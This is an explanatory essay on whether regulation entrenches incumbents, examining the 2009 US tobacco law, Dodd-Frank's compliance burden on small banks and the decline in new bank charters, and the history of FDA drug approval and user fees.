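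In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled against the FDA on another ground. It held that the agency's repeated refusals of flavoured products amounted to a rule, which the FDA should have opened to public comment before applying (Konnath 2026, *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*). Anderson (2026), writing on a site that campaigns for vaping, says more than 1.2 million products were affected (*US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*).

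The FDA had meanwhile relaxed its standard for one applicant. In May 2026 it authorised four products, including the first fruit flavours, from Glas, a much smaller company than Altria or Reynolds. According to an FDA memo described in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026), Glas's mango and blueberry flavours did not help smokers significantly more than tobacco flavour. Juul and NJOY had needed evidence of such a benefit for menthol. The FDA excused Glas because young people were unlikely to use its devices, which buyers have to unlock. A smaller company can therefore win authorisation, but the outcome depends heavily on the FDA's judgement, and a large company can better afford to apply again when that judgement changes.

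### How cigarette makers used the easier route

In 2018, university researchers bought eight varieties of Marlboro for laboratory studies. When they bought the same varieties again, starting in January 2020, some of the cigarettes had changed. *Tobacco Industry Abuse of the Substantial Equivalence Pathway* (Berman, Reisinger and colleagues, 2023) explains how the manufacturer could make such changes without a full application.

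The filters had changed. Small holes in a filter let in air, which dilutes the smoke and makes it feel milder. Smokers may then wrongly think the cigarette is less harmful, and there is evidence that the holes make cigarettes more dangerous because people inhale more deeply. In Marlboro Black Kings, the share of air drawn in through the filter had risen from 4.6% to 14.4%. In the other three Marlboro Black varieties, it had changed by 11 to 14 percentage points. Smokers had noticed, and one complained online in January 2019 that his Marlboro Black tasted "like a light cigarette".

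The researchers then retested 45 leading varieties from several companies. Seventeen had changed by at least five percentage points, and 12 of those were Marlboros.

On 24 January 2019 the FDA authorised a changed version of Marlboro Black Label as substantially equivalent to an older, different cigarette, Marlboro Blend No. 27. The FDA correctly found that the two had identical ventilation, but it did not compare the new Black Label with the version people had been smoking.

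The FDA also tolerates fairly large differences. Its 2021 rules treat a cigarette as having the "same characteristics" if its ventilation changes by up to 11 percentage points. Berman and colleagues trace this threshold to a 1980 industry study that found an effect on smokers at 12 points, although an FDA memo also cites a Philip Morris study that found an effect at eight. Since an authorised cigarette can serve as the comparison for the next one, a company could in principle go from no ventilation to 11%, then 22%, then 33%, without ever filing a full application.

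The word "abuse" in the title somewhat overstates the evidence. Berman and colleagues could not find an old Black Label Box to measure. They suspect it may not have been legally on sale before 2019, which would be another reason to compare the new version with a different cigarette, though not a reassuring one. They found no authorisation letters for many of the other changes, but the FDA's public list may be incomplete.

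The 2009 law allows a new cigarette onto the market if it is substantially equivalent to one on sale in February 2007. This route probably helps large firms more. A company with dozens of old cigarettes has dozens of possible comparisons and all the design records, while a newcomer would have to find out exactly how another company's cigarette was made in 2007. The FDA has also been lenient about the 2007 cutoff. Cigarettes launched between February 2007 and March 2011 could stay on sale while it considered their applications, and in 2018 it abandoned its review of about 1,500 of these.

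Makers of e-cigarettes complain that cigarettes, the most harmful product, have the easier route to market. Berman and colleagues think the complaint has "some merit", but they would respond by tightening the rules for cigarettes and oppose moving the 2007 date.

### The market that ignores the law

In January 2026 Altria's chief executive, Billy Gifford, told investors that illicit products made up more than 70% of the e-vapour category, according to CSP Daily News' *Altria's fourth-quarter revenues dip 2.1%* (2026). Altria wants the government to act against these products, so it has a reason to choose a high estimate.

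The FDA's enforcement record still suggests that the problem is large. In fiscal year 2025, two border operations seized more than 6.5 million unauthorised e-cigarette units worth well over $100 million, almost all of them from China. Border refusals of tobacco products rose from 100 in 2023 to 1,600 in 2024 and over 9,000 in 2025, though the increase is partly due to stricter policing.

Companies that obey the law pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for an application and may wait years for an answer, while importers that ignore it pay nothing unless the authorities catch them. In 2025 the FDA sought fines of a little over $21,000 each from shops and websites for selling unauthorised products, about 2.5% of the estimated cost of one bundled e-cigarette application. Importers also risk losing their stock, and the Justice Department sued 12 manufacturers, distributors and retailers that year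 to stop their sales.

The law has probably done more to keep out small companies that asked permission than those that did not. It may soon matter less for both groups. AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that guidelines the FDA posted in May 2026 could allow more unauthorised e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches onto the market, and that they surprised senior officials in the agency's own tobacco centre.

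### Did the law entrench Philip Morris?

When Congress passed the bill in June 2009, Philip Morris sold roughly 51% of American cigarettes, Reynolds less than 30% and Lorillard about 10%, according to CStore Decisions, a trade magazine for convenience stores. Reynolds's spokesman warned that the rules could "lock in the market leaders". Philip Gorham, an analyst at Morningstar, thought the marketing limits would be good for Altria. Michael Siegel, a physician at Boston University, said the bill made it "virtually impossible" for new brands to enter the market and would protect cigarettes from competition by less harmful products. Philip Morris's spokesman replied that the bill "treats everybody the same".

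Philip Morris is still by far the largest cigarette company, but its share of all cigarettes has fallen five or six percentage points in 16 years, to somewhere in the mid-40s on Altria's retail figures. That small loss is consistent with a slow-moving market, but not with a law that strengthened the leader, unless Philip Morris would have lost much more without it.

Discount brands have gained some of that share, especially since prices rose sharply in the early 2020s. The law left more room for this than Siegel expected. In 2016 a federal court ruled, in a case brought by Philip Morris, that a company can change a cigarette's label, and even its name, without FDA review. A firm that owns any cigarette from 2007 can therefore sell it under a new brand. A firm without one would have to buy an old product or get a new one through the FDA, so the law still creates a barrier, mostly for new companies.

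The number of large competitors has fallen since 2009, but the law is not an obvious cause. Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015 and sold several brands, including Winston and Kool, to Imperial Tobacco to satisfy antitrust regulators. Cigarette companies had been merging for years before the law as Americans smoked less, and Reynolds had combined with Brown & Williamson, another large manufacturer, in 2004.

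A study of share prices might help separate the law's effect from these trends. If investors expected it to favour Philip Morris, Altria's shares should have risen relative to Reynolds's and Lorillard's when the bill's chances improved. No such study of the 2009 law seems to exist. It would be hard to do well, because the bill had been before Congress in some form since 2004, so investors had plenty of time to adjust.

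Siegel's prediction about less harmful products was partly right. The FDA keeps most of them off the legal market, and cigarette companies now own many of the authorised ones. But this has not protected cigarettes from competition. Altria shipped 7.9% fewer cigarettes in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and blamed the decline partly on illicit e-cigarettes. Its position in the newer products is also weaker than Gorham expected when he said its smokeless brands put it "in pole position". The main device from its NJOY brand has been off the market since 2025 because of a patent dispute with Juul, and its nicotine pouch brand lost 5.3 percentage points of market share in a year while ZYN remained the leader.

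### What the public gained

The share of high school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 19.5% in 2009 and 6.0% in 2019, according to the federal Youth Risk Behavior Survey. It fell about 5% a year before the law and 11% a year after it. Most of the earlier fall came before 2003, so smoking was declining quite slowly when Congress acted.

The law is only one possible reason for the change. The federal tax on a pack of cigarettes rose from 39 cents to $1.01 in April 2009, two months before the law passed. Several states also raised their taxes, and from about 2011 many teenagers took up e-cigarettes, some of whom might otherwise have smoked. In 2020 about 3.6 million middle and high school students used e-cigarettes, four times the number who smoked cigarettes.

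Two parts of the law more plausibly reduced youth smoking. The law's user fees pay for the FDA's advertising against youth smoking, which began in 2014. FDA-funded evaluations estimated that the advertising kept several hundred thousand young people from starting. The law also banned fruit, sweet and other flavours in cigarettes from September 2009. Courtemanche, Palmer and Pesko (2017) compared teenagers with older people before and after the ban and estimated that it cut a teenager's chance of being a smoker by about 17%. They also found that some teenagers switched to menthol cigarettes, cigars and pipes, which the ban did not cover.

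The law's benefit to adults is less clear. Companies responded to the ban on "light" and "mild" by renaming their cigarettes, so Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold. In 2018 Berman's group measured ventilation of 31% to 38% in Marlboro Gold varieties, far above the Marlboro Blacks of the time. The FDA still attributes an estimated 490,000 deaths a year to smoking and second-hand smoke. Smoking can take decades to kill, so it is too early to judge the law by this number.

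Slow reviews may also have led to deaths if they kept smokers from products that would have helped them quit. In the studies behind the FDA's Juul2 decision, 20% to 35% of participants using the tobacco-flavoured pods had stopped smoking completely after six weeks, as had 28% to 49% of those using menthol. Six weeks is a short time, and many people who quit start again, but the FDA considered the evidence strong enough to authorise both flavours.

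The law's largest gap was menthol, which cools the throat and makes smoke easier to inhale. Congress exempted it from the flavour ban and told the FDA's scientific advisers to study it. They concluded in 2011 that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health. The FDA proposed a ban in 2022, the Biden administration postponed it in 2024, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025. Meanwhile, menthol's share of cigarette sales rose from a little over a quarter to more than a third.

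The menthol exemption mattered most to Lorillard, though Philip Morris also sells menthol cigarettes. Lorillard had opposed the bill and made most of its sales from Newport, the leading menthol brand. Newport now belongs to Reynolds, the bill's other large opponent.

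## Dodd-Frank: who supported it and what it cost small banks

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, almost two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed and the government rescued several of its rivals. The largest banks fought much of the law, whereas Philip Morris had asked for the 2009 tobacco law. Philip Morris's share of cigarette sales has slipped since then, but two of the large banks' chief executives later said that regulation was keeping competitors out.

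### What the Act required, and of which banks

The Act has sixteen titles. It created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to write and enforce rules on mortgages, credit cards and other household credit. It also created a procedure for winding up a large financial firm without a bailout. It moved many derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) into clearinghouses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and pay if one of them cannot. Its Volcker rule stopped banks from trading for their own profit in most markets.

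Size thresholds run through the law, and Congress raised several of them in 2018.

| Bank's assets | Under the 2010 Act | After the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Below $10 billion | Consumer rules apply, but the bank's usual regulator enforces them; no cap on debit card fees | Also exempt from the Volcker rule if it trades little; may choose a simpler capital test |
| $10 billion and above | Supervision by the consumer bureau, a cap on debit card fees, yearly stress tests run by the bank itself | Bureau supervision and fee cap remain; the bank's own stress tests end below $250 billion |
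| $50 billion and above | Stricter capital and liquidity standards, Federal Reserve stress tests, plans for the bank's own closure | Threshold rises to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve may apply the standards from $100 billion |

Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession.

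Levitin (2012), a law professor testifying to a House committee, found only a handful of Dodd-Frank provisions that meaningfully affected small banks' compliance work. He counted 13 titles with little or no bearing on small banks. The Congressional Research Service examined 14 major rules that regulators had issued since 2010 under Dodd-Frank or Basel III, a separate international agreement on bank capital, and found that 13 exempted small banks or gave them simpler terms. But exemptions are often partial, and someone at the bank has to read the rule to find out whether it applies.

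Another provision shifted some of the cost of deposit insurance from small banks to large ones. Until 2010, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) based banks' premiums on their domestic deposits. The Act based them on total assets minus tangible equity, which is roughly the assets a bank funds by borrowing. Large banks borrow much more from sources other than depositors, so their share of the premiums rose. Stigler observed in 1971 that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Community banks operate in nearly every congressional district, and their treatment in the Act fits his observation.

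### What the largest banks wanted in 2009 and 2010

Lawsuits made Philip Morris's lobbying files public, but no lawsuit has done this for the banks. The evidence about the banks' aims therefore comes from testimony, shareholder letters and press reports, in which companies have a strong incentive to sound responsible.

Much of the evidence shows opposition to the Dodd-Frank Act. The American Bankers Association, whose members include banks of every size, opposed the bill. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank, was on warm terms with President Obama until "the long fight over the Dodd-Frank Act", according to American Banker's *JPM's Dimon Sounds Off on Regulators, Succession and Treasury Job*. Dimon said he supported most of what was in the Act. But according to Fortune's *What JPMorgan's Dimon is complaining about now* (2012), he was among Wall Street's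 loudest critics of reform and once called it un-American to make the largest banks hold more capital than small ones.

Goldman Sachs is the better example for the view that big banks wanted the law. In the spring of 2010, its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, and its president, Gary Cohn, wrote to shareholders that they supported higher capital and liquidity levels and clearinghouses for standard derivatives. The Right Field Line's *Obama picks fake fight; Street smiles pugnaciously* (2010), a blog's copy of a column by the journalist Timothy Carney, presents the letter as a sign that reform would help Goldman's profits. On 27 April, Blankfein told a Senate subcommittee that he was "generally supportive" of the bill and that "the biggest beneficiary of reform is Wall Street itself".

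The Volokh Conspiracy's *An Unwelcome Endorsement* (2010) quotes him as saying that the biggest risk was the risk "financial institutions have with each other", a reason unrelated to smaller competitors. A bank that trades with dozens of others loses money if one of them fails, a risk Goldman had reason to take seriously after Lehman's collapse, so it can want stricter capital rules for all of them. He also admitted that he did not know all the bill's details. He could not speak to the provisions on community banks, according to a report in The Hill reproduced on *Democrat Dirty Laundry*, a Republican campaign page run by the NRCC. He is therefore unlikely to have backed the bill because of its effect on those banks.

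He also had little to lose by voicing support. The House had already passed its version, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had sued Goldman for fraud eleven days before the hearing, so opposing reform publicly would have looked bad. The measures he praised were a small part of a bill that would also restrict Goldman's trading. Just after Congress passed it, analysts estimated that it could cut the firm's earnings by as much as a tenth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Goldman Sachs could be largely unaffected by financial overhaul* (2010), though by August the newspaper thought Goldman might escape almost unharmed.

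After the Act passed, the big banks tried to change the parts that cost them most. One provision would have made banks separate some of their derivatives trading from the rest of the bank. Fortune (2015) cites a Bloomberg report that Dimon was a key player in the industry's effort to undo it, and JPMorgan would have been among the banks most affected. Congress repealed most of the provision in December 2014. This is an example of what Carpenter calls corrosive capture, and it fits the view that industry influence usually weakens rules.

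Carney writes in the Washington Examiner that the bank lobby's message in early 2011 was "hands off Dodd-Frank". If so, the banks had stopped asking for repeal within a year of losing the fight over the law. They may have valued it as a barrier to competitors. Another possible reason is that they had already begun paying lawyers and consultants to prepare for it, and a new fight would have brought more uncertainty. Carpenter and Moss answered Viscusi's argument about textile firms and cotton dust the same way.

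### Dimon's moat and Blankfein's barriers

The two remarks that critics quote most often came well after the law passed.

In February 2013 Keith Horowitz, an analyst at Citi, reported a conversation with Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan. Horowitz was surprised that Dimon did not list regulation among his main worries. In Horowitz's account, Dimon believed that higher capital requirements, the Volcker rule and derivatives reform would make it harder for smaller firms to enter the market, and so give JPMorgan a "bigger moat". Business Insider's *The 4 Things That Worry Jamie Dimon* (2013) quotes only those two words from Dimon on the subject, and the rest is Horowitz's summary.

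Blankfein was more explicit two years later. According to *Regulation and competition* (2015), a blog post that quotes the *Wall Street Journal*, he said that stricter regulatory and technology requirements had "raised the barriers to entry higher than at any other time in modern history". He added that the business was expensive for firms without enough market share. He did not say how much of the increase came from regulation and how much from technology.

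Both men were speaking to people who follow bank shares, so they had a reason to present a cost as an advantage. Still, it's hard to see why they would invent one that was bound to annoy regulators. Their remarks are decent evidence that large banks expected to gain from the rules. But both men's banks had resisted important parts of the rules, so the remarks do little to show that the banks had sought them for that purpose.

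The gain Dimon described also differs from the one in Salop and Scheffman's theory, in which the leader earns more on each sale. Dimon expected prices and margins to fall and JPMorgan to make up the difference by winning customers from firms that could not survive on thin margins. If its profit on each dollar of business fell by 10%, JPMorgan would need about 11% more business to earn what it had earned before. A bank may therefore do better than its rivals and still be worse off than it would have been without the rule, which would explain why Dimon fought rules he thought would widen his moat.

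The smaller firms he had in mind were probably not community banks either. Capital surcharges and derivatives rules matter to a firm that wants to compete with JPMorgan on Wall Street. A bank with $100 million in assets that lends to farmers has never been in that market, and it complains about the cost of complying with Dodd-Frank.

### What bankers report spending

State regulators have collected most of the direct evidence on cost. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), their national association, surveys community banks every year, and in 2015 it asked them how much they had spent on compliance in 2014. It received 974 responses from 39 states, all from banks with assets below $10 billion. If these were typical, compliance in the areas covered by the survey cost community banks about $4.5 billion a year, according to Dodd Frank Update.

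AIER (2019), the website of a free-market institute, reports that a community bankers' representative told Congress in 2012 that the Act had raised smaller banks' costs by $50 billion a year, or about 12% of total bank operating costs. That figure probably refers to the whole industry, because small banks can hardly have spent $50 billion more because of one law if they spent $4.5 billion on compliance in total.

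In the St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016), the economists Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Clark Neely used the same survey to compare banks of different sizes. They dropped respondents that were not commercial banks, gave no compliance costs or could not be matched to other data, leaving 469 banks. They divided each bank's compliance spending by its noninterest expense, which covers running costs such as salaries, buildings and computers, but not interest paid to depositors.

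Banks with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of $163,800 on compliance, or 8.7% of noninterest expense. Those with $1 billion to $10 billion spent $1.8 million, or 2.9%. These averages imply that the larger banks had about 33 times the noninterest expense of the smaller ones but only 11 times the compliance costs. Compliance costs therefore rise with a bank's size, but much more slowly than the bank grows. At the larger banks' 2.9%, the smallest banks would have saved about $109,000 a year each, roughly the cost of one full-time and one part-time employee.

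The St. Louis Fed economists found no sign that larger banks spent proportionally less because they complied less carefully. They looked at the confidential ratings that examiners give to banks' managers and found that the groups of larger banks tended to contain a greater proportion of top-rated banks.

Siems (2025), in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, extended the comparison to ten years of CSBS surveys. Each year bankers estimated what share of their spending in five areas went to compliance. Siems, CSBS's chief economist, compared the smallest quarter of responding banks with the largest quarter. In 2024 these were banks with assets below $188 million and above $922 million. The table gives the lowest and highest yearly averages from 2015 to 2024.

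| Type of expense | Share spent on compliance, smallest quarter | Share spent on compliance, largest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 11.0–15.5% | 5.6–9.6% |
| Data processing | 16.5–22.4% | 10.1–14.0% |
| Legal | 16.8–31.1% | 13.7–20.8% |
| Accounting and auditing | 41.2–49.9% | 25.7–39.9% |
| Consulting | 49.2–63.7% | 18.8–30.3% |

The gap was statistically significant in every year for every category except legal fees, where it was significant only in 2017. It was widest for consulting, probably because small banks hire outsiders for work that larger banks give to their own staff.

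Bankers who dislike regulation may overstate its cost in these surveys, and the St. Louis Fed economists warn that small banks may have an incentive to do so. Only 9% to 12% of banks answered Siems's question in any year, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. The answers were similar for ten years, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but consistent exaggeration would produce the same pattern. The Congressional Research Service's *An Analysis of the Regulatory Burden on Small Banks* notes that banks do not track compliance costs spread throughout their operations, so they cannot simply look up the figure.

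A more basic difficulty is that the surveys covered all compliance. Small banks had been reporting suspicious transactions under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and documenting their loans for decades before Dodd-Frank. If the smallest banks were already spending 7% of their running costs on compliance in 2009, Dodd-Frank and everything else since then would account for only 1.7 points of the 8.7%. Nobody ran the same survey in 2009, so the real figure is unknown. When Peirce, Robinson and Stratmann surveyed about 200 small banks, a large majority called Dodd-Frank more burdensome than the Bank Secrecy Act, but these were opinions rather than measurements of the burden.

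The surveys also leave out every bank with more than $10 billion in assets, so they show that tiny banks bear a heavier burden than mid-sized ones but not how either group compares with JPMorgan.

### What changed after 2010

Hogan and Burns (2019), in *Has Dodd–Frank affected bank expenses?*, used the accounts of US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2016 instead of asking bankers. They tested whether noninterest expenses rose after the Act passed, or in step with the number of banking regulations. Their main estimate is an increase of $64.5 billion a year, with a range from $58.7 billion to $86.1 billion. Cohn, who co-signed Goldman's friendly letter in 2010, claimed by 2017 that regulation cost "literally hundreds of billions of dollars" a year.

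Other researchers who looked at similar accounts found little or no increase in costs. According to AIER, where Burns discussed the work, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond judged the increase too small to affect profits much, and the Government Accountability Office found in 2015 that noninterest expenses had stayed flat or fallen since 2010.

Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without the Act. Banks' running costs had been falling relative to their assets since long before the crisis, and Hogan and Burns assume that the decline would have continued. Suppose a bank had $1 billion in assets and spent $30 million on running costs in both 2010 and 2016, with no growth in assets. If the earlier trend would have brought its costs down to $27 million by 2016, Hogan and Burns would count the $3 million difference as an increase.

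Their assumption is reasonable, but it relies heavily on a trend that might have ended anyway. The Act applied to the whole country at once, so there is no group of unaffected American banks to compare with, and their estimate also includes anything else that raised costs after 2010. For example, Hogan and Burns find that large banks spent an extra $12.42 billion a year on legal fees, but settling accusations of misconduct is different from complying with Dodd-Frank. Fortune reported that JPMorgan alone took a charge of nearly $1 billion for legal expenses in the last three months of 2014.

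Hogan (2019), in *Costs of Compliance With the Dodd-Frank Act*, says the law affected small banks disproportionately, meaning that their spending rose by a larger percentage than large banks' spending did. It is less clear that the increase was disproportionate to their size. Banks with less than $10 billion in assets held about 10% of the industry's assets but accounted for only about 7% of the increase in legal fees and 4% of the increase in data processing costs. However, their spending on auditing and consulting rose by about $70 million and $110 million a year. Both increases were statistically significant, while the changes at large banks were not.

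Cyree's *The Effects of Regulatory Compliance for Small Banks Around Crisis‐Based Regulation* (2016) compares the effects of three laws on holding companies with less than $5 billion in assets, using data from 1991 to 2014: a banking law passed after an earlier crisis, the USA PATRIOT Act and Dodd-Frank. The first had little effect, and the second led to modest increases in staff and pay. After Dodd-Frank, five of the six indicators moved in the direction of a heavier burden. Small banks employed more people, paid more in salaries relative to assets, made fewer loans per employee, spent less on technology and earned less. This is the best evidence that the post-2010 rules added to the existing burden, although very low interest rates also reduced small banks' earnings in those years.

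A fourth method infers the cost of the rules from how banks behave near the size thresholds. If crossing $10 billion in assets is expensive, some banks will hold back their growth to stay below it, and the amount they give up indicates what they think the extra rules would cost. Using this approach, *Watch What They Do*, by Alvero, Ando and Xiao, estimates that the rules starting at $10 billion were equivalent to a 0.41% tax on annual profits, and those starting at $50 billion to a further 0.11%. It puts the total for a bank with $50 billion in assets at $4.16 million a year, or about 52 compliance officers. That is modest for a bank of that size, but it leaves out the cost of rules that apply to every bank.

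### Which rules hurt small banks, and which helped

James DiSalvo and Ryan Johnston of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia (2016) examined the rules one at a time and reached more cautious conclusions than most. They concluded that the new mortgage rules probably affected small banks significantly, despite many exemptions. New capital requirements may also have affected small banks' commercial property lending, but these came from Basel III, not Dodd-Frank.

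Even the mortgage rules had an advantage for small lenders. A loan that meets the consumer bureau's standard for a "qualified mortgage" protects the bank against lawsuits from borrowers. According to Pachkowski (2016), in *Philly Fed examines cost of Dodd-Frank on small banks*, DiSalvo and Johnston called reports of total compliance costs "largely anecdotal" and wanted more time and analysis before estimating the increase.

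The cap on debit card fees favoured small banks. When a customer pays by debit card, the shop's bank pays a fee to the customer's bank. The cap cut this fee from about 44 cents to about 22 cents a transaction for banks above $10 billion, while small banks kept their old fees. On a million debit payments a year, a small bank now collects about $220,000 more than a large bank would. That exceeds the average compliance bill of the smallest banks in the 2014 survey, though most of those banks would have far fewer transactions. Levitin (2013) told Congress that the cap made small institutions more competitive against large ones. Small banks had complained that competition would force their fees down too. DiSalvo and Johnston found no evidence of this, but did not rule it out in the longer term.

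The largest banks could also borrow more cheaply because investors expected the government to rescue them, an advantage that the Act's stricter rules for the biggest banks were meant to remove. When Dodd-Frank became law, the largest banks' funding cost 37% less than that of the smallest, and in 2011 it still cost about a third less, according to FA Magazine's *Obama's Bid to End Too-Big-to-Fail Undercut as Big Banks Grow*. One year is too short to judge the law, but a gap that large probably mattered more to competition than the difference in compliance costs. Levitin argued in 2012 that Congress should make it more expensive to be big rather than slightly cheaper to be small.

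### Why almost nobody opened a bank

A new bank needs a charter from a state or the federal government, and FDIC approval to take insured deposits. These requirements amount to a licence and are much older than Dodd-Frank. Under them, people opened more than 130 banks a year on average between 1976 and 2009, but only four in total from 2010 to 2015. *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession* (McCord, Prescott and Sablik, 2015) describes one of the four, the Bank of Bird-in-Hand, formed in 2013 to serve the Amish community in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania.

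The number of banks fell by an unusual 14% from 2007 to 2013, with the largest proportional losses among banks below $100 million in assets. McCord and Prescott (2014), in *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry*, attribute about two-thirds of the drop to this collapse in new banks. They show that banks were failing or selling themselves at about the same rate as before the crisis. So the popular account that compliance costs drove small banks out of business is wrong for those years. If the rules did harm, it was mostly by discouraging people from starting banks.

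Adams and Gramlich, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, estimate in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014) that at least 75% of the decline in new bank openings would have happened without any new regulation. They modelled the decision to open a bank in a given county and year between 1976 and 2013, using data that included local population, income and unemployment, borrowers' credit records, and the federal funds rate (the interest rate at which banks lend to each other overnight).

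Low interest rates hurt new banks more than established ones. Established banks still earn interest on loans they made years ago at higher rates, which new banks don't have. New banks also need time to find borrowers, so they kept about 22% of their assets in overnight loans to other banks, compared with less than 4% for small established banks. Those overnight loans earn almost nothing when the overnight rate is near zero. From 1984 to 2013, the correlation between the federal funds rate and interest margins was 0.92 for new banks and 0.65 for small established ones.

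Adams and Gramlich give two other reasons not to blame regulation. Banks' running costs relative to assets did not visibly jump after 2010. Established banks also stopped expanding into new counties at the same time, although the rules for new banks did not apply to them. One of those rules, which the FDIC adopted in 2009, held new banks to their approved business plans for seven years instead of three.

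Their estimate doesn't mean that regulation caused the other 25%. They say regulation's separate effect is hard to measure because the new rules and the weak economy arrived together. The model also had to predict how people would behave with interest rates near zero, which had never happened in the decades before the crisis. Later evidence weakens the interest-rate explanation. The federal funds rate stayed above 5% from May 2023 until September 2024, yet CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Improve the Bank Charter Application Process* (2025) still described new bank formation as at an all-time low. The FDIC had gone back to three years in 2016, so that rule cannot explain the low either.

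The same article blames a burdensome multi-agency application process, and notes that Americans increasingly get financial services from nonbank technology companies. The two may be connected, because a founder who can offer payments or loans without a charter has less reason to apply for one, especially when regulators have been reluctant to approve such applicants. That would make the charter process a bigger obstacle than Dodd-Frank's compliance costs.

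Some economists do blame the Act. Ruhl (2019), in *The Dodd-Frank Act and Small Bank Creation*, links the fall in new small banks to regulatory costs that do not depend on a bank's size. *The Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Small Business* makes a similar argument about lending, since a fixed cost per loan matters most for small loans. Small loans have fallen as a share of business lending since 2010, about twice as much at small banks as at large ones, even though the economy recovered. The lending study controls for the business cycle, so it is stronger evidence than the timing alone.

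Small banks, however, began disappearing long before 2010. The number of commercial banks in the United States fell about 3% a year, from about 14,500 in 1984 to 7,300 in 2007, as states and then Congress removed limits on branches and mergers. In Siems's figures, the number fell about 3.4% a year, from 5,338 in 2015 to 3,914 in 2024. Most of the decline looks like a continuation of the earlier trend, though the Act may have contributed to the slightly faster pace.

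### Raising the thresholds

In May 2018 Congress passed a law relaxing some Dodd-Frank rules, with support from both parties. It was popular as help for community banks, but much larger banks had the most to gain. The law raised the asset threshold for one category of supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion, which freed a bank with $60 billion in assets from that category entirely. Small banks got a simpler capital test, fewer examinations and a shorter quarterly report. An analyst quoted in Banking Exchange's *Reg burden hits small hardest* called their relief more modest, because they were already exempt from some of the rules that Congress was relaxing. Banks also had to pay to dismantle systems they had built for the old rules.

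Measured effects of the 2018 law easing Dodd-Frank on small banks are hard to find. In Siems's surveys, the smallest quarter of banks spent a larger share of their personnel costs on compliance than the largest quarter did. That gap was widest in 2019, the first full year after the law, at 8.2 percentage points, and narrowest in 2023, at 3.8 points. But the gap for accounting and auditing costs was widest in 2024, at 17 points. The number of banks fell by about 4% a year from 2015 to 2018 and 3% a year from 2018 to 2024. The slower decline could be a sign of relief, but it could also reflect the pandemic, when government loan programmes raised small banks' earnings.

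The change at the top of the range did clearer harm. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, had asked the Senate in 2015 to raise the $50 billion threshold. The bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, and the government protected all its depositors. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers, the bank's supervisors, and the looser approach to supervision that followed the 2018 law. Firms just above a threshold have a reason to ask regulators or lawmakers to raise it.

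In November 2025 the FDIC raised several older thresholds and tied them to inflation. The size at which a bank must have outside auditors examine its internal controls rose from $1 billion to $5 billion. Auditing is one of the areas where Siems found the widest gaps, but the smallest banks in his surveys had always been far below the old limit, so the change does not help them.

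## Drug approval: who supported it and which firms bear its cost

A drug company needs the FDA's permission for every new product, whereas a bank needs a charter only once. Congress developed the drug approval requirement over half a century, and the industry's attitude toward it changed during that time.

### From a safety check to proof that a drug works

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Makers of patent medicines had spent years fighting drafts of a stricter drug law, but Congress passed one the next year. The law required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. The FDA had at most 180 days to object, and if it didn't, the company could start selling.

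The 1962 law began as an attack on high prices. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings in his antitrust subcommittee, where critics accused companies of patenting minor variants of old drugs and promoting them with exaggerated claims. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) quotes a former company medical director who testified that drug makers "market so many of their failures".

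Kefauver's bill would also have made companies license patented drugs to competitors after three years. The industry fought that clause hardest, and senators removed it. Drug makers also resisted much of the rest, and the bill was in trouble until American newspapers reported in the summer of 1962 that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had caused thousands of babies to be born with deformed limbs. After that, nobody in Congress voted against it. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, which made the drug an odd argument for a new one, but the manufacturer had given it to American doctors for experimental use with very little supervision.

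The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug did what its label claimed, and gave the FDA control over how they tested drugs on people. Companies also could no longer start selling a drug if the FDA missed the 180-day deadline. If a licence means that a company can't sell until officials approve, drugs have needed one only since 1962.

Unlike the 2009 tobacco law, which sheltered established cigarette makers, the new drug standard applied to products that established companies already sold. The FDA reviewed the drugs it had cleared since 1938 and, over about two decades, judged more than 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Only drugs from before 1938 largely escaped. This suggests the law was not written to protect incumbents. Industry lobbying still shaped the outcome, as Congress kept the costly tests but dropped the clause that would have helped competitors.

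### Fees in return for deadlines

The industry supported the next big change, the introduction of user fees. According to BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026), a paper by the biotechnology industry's trade group, by 1992 the FDA was taking more than three times the 180 days on average, and more than 70% of new medicines had been reaching patients abroad first. By its account, companies agreed "after some debate" to pay the fees if they were reasonable, if all the money went to drug reviews, and if the FDA committed itself to targets for speed.

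BIO has an interest in presenting the fees as a success, but its explanation of the motive is easy to believe, because a company with a finished drug loses sales every month it waits for approval. The FDA aims to review a standard application in ten months and a priority one in six, counted from 60 days after submission. Fees pay for more than 75% of the drug review programme.

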